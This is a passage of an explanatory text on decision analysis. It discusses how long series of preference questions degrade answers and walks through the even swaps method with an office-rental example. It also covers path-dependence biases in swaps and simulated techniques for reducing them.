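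### How a long series changes the choices

A single comparison may narrow the possible functions only a little, but *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* (Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall, 2022) found that asking for more comparisons can backfire. The paper argues that people who answer many similar questions develop shortcuts that suit the task, such as checking only one or two attributes, and may not use those shortcuts in real decisions.

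Their clearest evidence on options with several attributes comes from eye-tracking data on 70 people. Each person made 20 choices among four laptops that differed on six attributes, including price, screen size and processor speed. Each also made one choice among six laptops, either before or after the series. One randomly drawn participant received a laptop they had chosen.

People looked at 77% of the information shown in the first question and 61% in the last, by which point they were concentrating on fewer attributes. The inferred values changed too. Estimates from the first eight questions valued larger screens more than smaller ones, but this difference disappeared as the researchers added later answers.

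The researchers then used the answers to predict the separate choice. When that choice came after the series, the predictions were best using only the first six answers, and gave an average probability of 69% to the laptop the person had chosen. When it came before the series, they were best using the first three answers, at 56%. Adding the remaining answers made the predictions worse in both cases. The decline was partly linked to the narrower focus that the eye tracker had recorded.

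Everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the content of the later questions could explain some of the decline. But Li and colleagues found similar limits in a different task, where people chose between smaller amounts of money soon and larger amounts later, and a program adapted each question to their earlier answers. The program's estimates predicted choices in another task best after seven questions, and stopped getting better at predicting people's credit scores at about the same point. The researchers point out that adaptive questions get harder because the program offers options that are closer and closer in value. FITradeoff and PAPRIKA can have the same problem.

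These results cast some doubt on sessions with 25 or 30 choices, but they don't mean that six choices are enough for one person. Six attributes with four levels each have 18 unknown values, which three or six choices can't determine. Li and colleagues could make predictions from so few answers because their statistical model used the other participants' answers to fill the gaps. An analyst helping one person find an apartment has no such group. After six choices, the analyst can still report the preferences that hold in every value function that fits the answers, but many pairs of apartments may remain unranked.

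## Choosing by even swaps without a value function

An analyst helping one person choose among a few apartments may not need a value function. With even swaps, the decision maker changes the options on paper until one clearly beats the rest. John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the method in *Even swaps* (1998). In their view, decisions are hard because each objective has its own basis of comparison, not because there are many trade-offs. That basis may be an exact number, a relationship such as high or low, or a description.

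In a swap, the analyst changes an option's level on one attribute, and the decision maker says what change on another attribute would leave the option as good as before. Her €840 answer was a swap that turned A, at €1,000 and 9 km from work, into an equally good apartment at €840 and 12 km. B is also 12 km from work and 500 m from the shops but costs €790, so B dominates the changed A. B is therefore better than the real A too, and she can cross A off.

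With more options, the analyst uses swaps to make them all equal on one attribute. That attribute no longer separates the options, so the analyst sets it aside, removes any dominated options and repeats the process with another attribute until one option is left.

### The office example

Bouyssou and Pirlot work through an example from Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, in which a consultant chooses among five offices. The attributes are his commute, the share of his clients who live nearby, the level of services (A for all facilities, B for telephone and fax, C for none), the size and the monthly cost. Bold type marks the levels that each swap changes.

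| Office | Commute (min) | Clients nearby | Services | Size (sq ft) | Monthly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45 | 50% | A | 800 | $1,850 | Out: d is clearly better |
| b | 25 | 80% | B | 700 | $1,700 | |
| c | 20 | 70% | C | 500 | $1,500 | |
| d | 25 | 85% | A | 950 | $1,900 | |
| e | 30 | 75% | C | 700 | $1,750 | Out: b dominates it |
| c after swap 1 | **25** | **78%** | C | 500 | $1,500 | |
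| c after swap 2 | 25 | 78% | **B** | 500 | **$1,750** | Out: b dominates it |
| d after swap 3 | 25 | 85% | **B** | 950 | **$1,800** | Chosen |
| b after swap 4 | 25 | 80% | B | **950** | **$1,950** | Out: the changed d dominates it |

The consultant can eliminate offices a and e without making any swaps. Office b dominates e. Office d doesn't quite dominate a, because a is $50 cheaper, but the consultant feels that d's shorter commute, extra clients and extra space more than make up for the $50.

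The analyst turns to the commute next because b and d already have 25-minute commutes, so only c's has to change. The analyst asks how much the share of clients living nearby would have to rise to make up for a commute to c that is five minutes longer, and the consultant says 8 percentage points. He would then pay $250 a month more to raise c's services from C to B. After these two swaps, b is better than c on clients, size and cost.

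He would need d to cost $100 less to accept level B services instead of A. Finally, he would pay $250 more for b if it had another 250 square feet. Now b and d differ only in clients and cost, and d is better on both.

Swap 3 wasn't necessary, so the example needs only three matching answers. After swap 4, b costs $1,950 and has 950 square feet, and the original d dominates it because d costs $1,900 and has better services and more clients.

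The consultant's answers could also have been somewhat different without changing the eliminations. Office b would still have eliminated c if he had asked for 10 percentage points instead of 8, or had offered only $200 for the better services. Without swap 3, d would still have eliminated b if he had valued the extra space at $200. The analyst asks for exact amounts, but each elimination requires only that an amount be above or below some limit, so a choice question might sometimes have been enough.

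### What the method saves

A full value function for five attributes would take 19 answers by the earlier count. The office example would need 17, because services have only three levels. The analyst would ask for 12 midvalues on the other four attributes, one score for level B services and four matching answers for the weights. Even swaps took four answers, plus the judgement that d is better than a.

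With even swaps, the consultant answers questions about offices he could really rent, or slightly altered versions of them, rather than the trade-off procedure's questions about an office that is worst on almost every attribute. He also does not have to score a 25-minute commute or judge how much commuting matters compared with cost.

Even swaps also assume less about his preferences than an additive value function does, because the dominance steps need only weak independence. In a swap, he judges one office with all its levels stated, so he can value extra space more in an office with better services. But he has to remember the common level of any attribute the analyst has set aside. If he forgets that every remaining office is 25 minutes away, he may answer the later questions with a different commute in mind.

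He still has to answer the hardest kind of question, because for each swap he must state the exact change that leaves him indifferent. Bouyssou and Pirlot concede that even the question about c's commute is not easy. They advise starting with an attribute that needs few swaps and compensating on one that varies continuously, such as cost, rather than on services.

### More options and new options

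The office example needed few swaps because it had few options and dominance removed some of them early. In the worst case, no option drops out until the analyst has made it equal to a rival on every attribute but one. With m options and n attributes, this takes (m − 1)(n − 1) swaps. For five attributes, that is 16 swaps with five offices and 76 with twenty, while assessing the value function takes 19 answers however many offices there are. Dominance will usually keep the number of swaps well below the maximum, but the analyst can't know in advance by how much.

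If a new office comes on the market, the consultant has to answer another round of questions, which Bouyssou and Pirlot expect to be highly frustrating. The round can be short if d is still available, because he only has to compare the new office with d, which takes at most four swaps. If someone else rents d first, he doesn't know which office is his second choice, because his answers show that b is better than c and e, but he has never compared b with a.

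Bouyssou and Pirlot also think even swaps may not suit decisions in large organisations. Even swaps produce only a recommendation, whereas a value function gives people something to examine and argue about, and lets the analyst test how the result changes when an uncertain answer changes.

### Why the order of the swaps matters

In theory, every sequence of swaps leads to the same option. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) tested this experimentally in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* and found that different sequences systematically led people to different choices. They call this path dependence and attribute it to scale compatibility and loss aversion, whose effects can add up from one swap to the next.

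The choice between apartments B and C shows how this can happen. Suppose the decision maker's true preferences are those from the trade-off procedure, but when she makes a swap she gives 20% too much weight to the attribute she answers in and 10% too much to whatever she is giving up. She makes every swap by adjusting the rent. The analyst can either change C to match B's commute and distance to the shops, or change B to match C's.

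| Apartment changed | Rent after both swaps, no bias | Rent after both swaps, with bias | Rent of the other apartment | Choice with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, moved to 12 km and 500 m | €695 | €735 | €790 | C |
| B, moved to 5 km and 100 m | €1,365 | €1,206 | €1,230 | B |

Without bias, C wins on both paths. When she changes C, she gives up a short commute and nearby shops in return for a lower rent. Scale compatibility makes a small rent cut seem sufficient, but loss aversion makes her ask for a larger one, so the two biases partly cancel out. When she changes B, she gives up money, and both biases make her offer too little. The changed B then has too low a rent, so she chooses it over C.

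Both swaps on the second path contain the same error, but neither is wrong enough to reverse the choice by itself, so an analyst who checked them one at a time might see no cause for concern.

### Ways to keep biases from adding up

One remedy is to improve the individual answers. *Path Dependency in the Even Swaps Method*, a master's thesis that Hämäläinen supervised, describes a separate experiment that had people think about each trade-off from two reference points and found no effect of loss aversion when they did. Instructions meant to reduce scale compatibility did not work. In the apartment example, removing loss aversion alone would make C win on both paths, though only by €16 on one and €23 on the other.

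The other approach accepts the biased answers and arranges the swaps so that the errors offset each other. *Path Dependence in Operational Research* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) gives an example with three attributes whose true weights are equal. Suppose a person doubles the weight of whichever attribute she answers in. If she answers in the first attribute when comparing it with the second, and in the second when comparing it with the third, the weights come out as 4 : 2 : 1. If she also compares the third with the first, answering in the third, the errors cancel out and the best fit is 1 : 1 : 1.

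For even swaps, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, propose four techniques:

- **A virtual reference option.** The analyst invents an option with middling levels and changes all the real options to match it. Each real option then gains on some attributes and loses on others, so loss aversion doesn't work against the same option every time.
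- **An auxiliary measuring stick.** The decision maker makes all her adjustments on an attribute where the options start out equal. If B and C had the same floor area, she could express the differences in rent, commute and shops in square metres. Too much weight on floor area would then shrink all three differences in the same proportion, instead of favouring the cheaper apartment.
- **Rotating the reference point.** The options take turns as the one that the others have to match.
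- **Restarting.** After eliminating some options, the analyst returns the others to their original levels, which removes the errors that have built up.

Suppose the analyst compares B and C using a virtual reference, an apartment 8 km from work and 300 m from the shops, where 300 m scores 0.5. The same biased decision maker would lower C's rent to €969 and raise B's to €989. C wins, as it should, but by €20 instead of the €110 it would win by without bias. The analyst also needs four swaps instead of two.

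Lahtinen and colleagues tested the techniques on simulated decision makers, because even students would find it cumbersome to go through every version repeatedly. *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, a presentation of this work, gives the details. The simulated people gave the measuring stick 1.1 to 1.5 times its proper weight and losses 1 to 1.4 times theirs, and in half the settings they also made random errors. They chose among two, five or eight options with three, five or eight attributes, and the researchers generated 5,000 random sets of options for each case. The table shows how often each method led to the same choice as an unbiased process.

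| Method | Same choice as without bias |
|---|---|
| Changing all options to match one real option | 86% |
| Virtual reference | 92% |
| Virtual reference and auxiliary measuring stick | 94% |
| Two options at a time, with auxiliary measuring stick, rotating reference and restarts | 93% |
| Two options at a time, with auxiliary measuring stick, virtual reference and restarts | 98% |

The version that reached 98% takes about twice as many swaps as the others, which cancels much of the effort the method saves. Adding only a virtual reference also improves on the basic version and takes fewer swaps. All the new versions gained more over the basic one as the number of attributes rose.

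These percentages are probably too favourable for real people. The simulated biases multiply every answer by a fixed factor, and the techniques work by cancelling such factors. Without random errors, the best version was right every time. But Bleichrodt and Pinto found that real biases vary in size, so they would cancel less completely. Doubling the number of swaps could also tire people or encourage shortcuts, and the simulation did not include fatigue.

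An earlier simulation, Jenytin's (2016) *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, compared six rules for choosing the next swap. It generated 2,500 random problems for each combination of problem size, weights, biases and random error. A rule from Lahtinen and Hämäläinen's paper on even swaps did best in 72% of these settings. The basic method of equalising one attribute after another never did best, and it fell further behind as the problems got larger. Jenytin warns against tailoring the rules too closely to two biases when people may have others. He adds that people who can't choose their own measuring stick may be less sure of their answers.

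*A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* (Mustajoki and Hämäläinen, 2005) describes Smart-Swaps, a web program that helps the user choose her swaps. As she makes them, the program keeps track of what her answers imply about her preferences. It uses this partial information to point out options that are practically dominated, as office a was, and to suggest attributes for the next swap. Jenytin proposes adding rules against bias to such programs, but the shortest sequence of swaps may not be the one on which the errors cancel. For the apartments, changing B and changing C take two swaps each, and only the decision maker who changes C ends up with the right apartment. If she has time for two more questions, she can also go through the swaps in the other direction and see whether she still chooses C.
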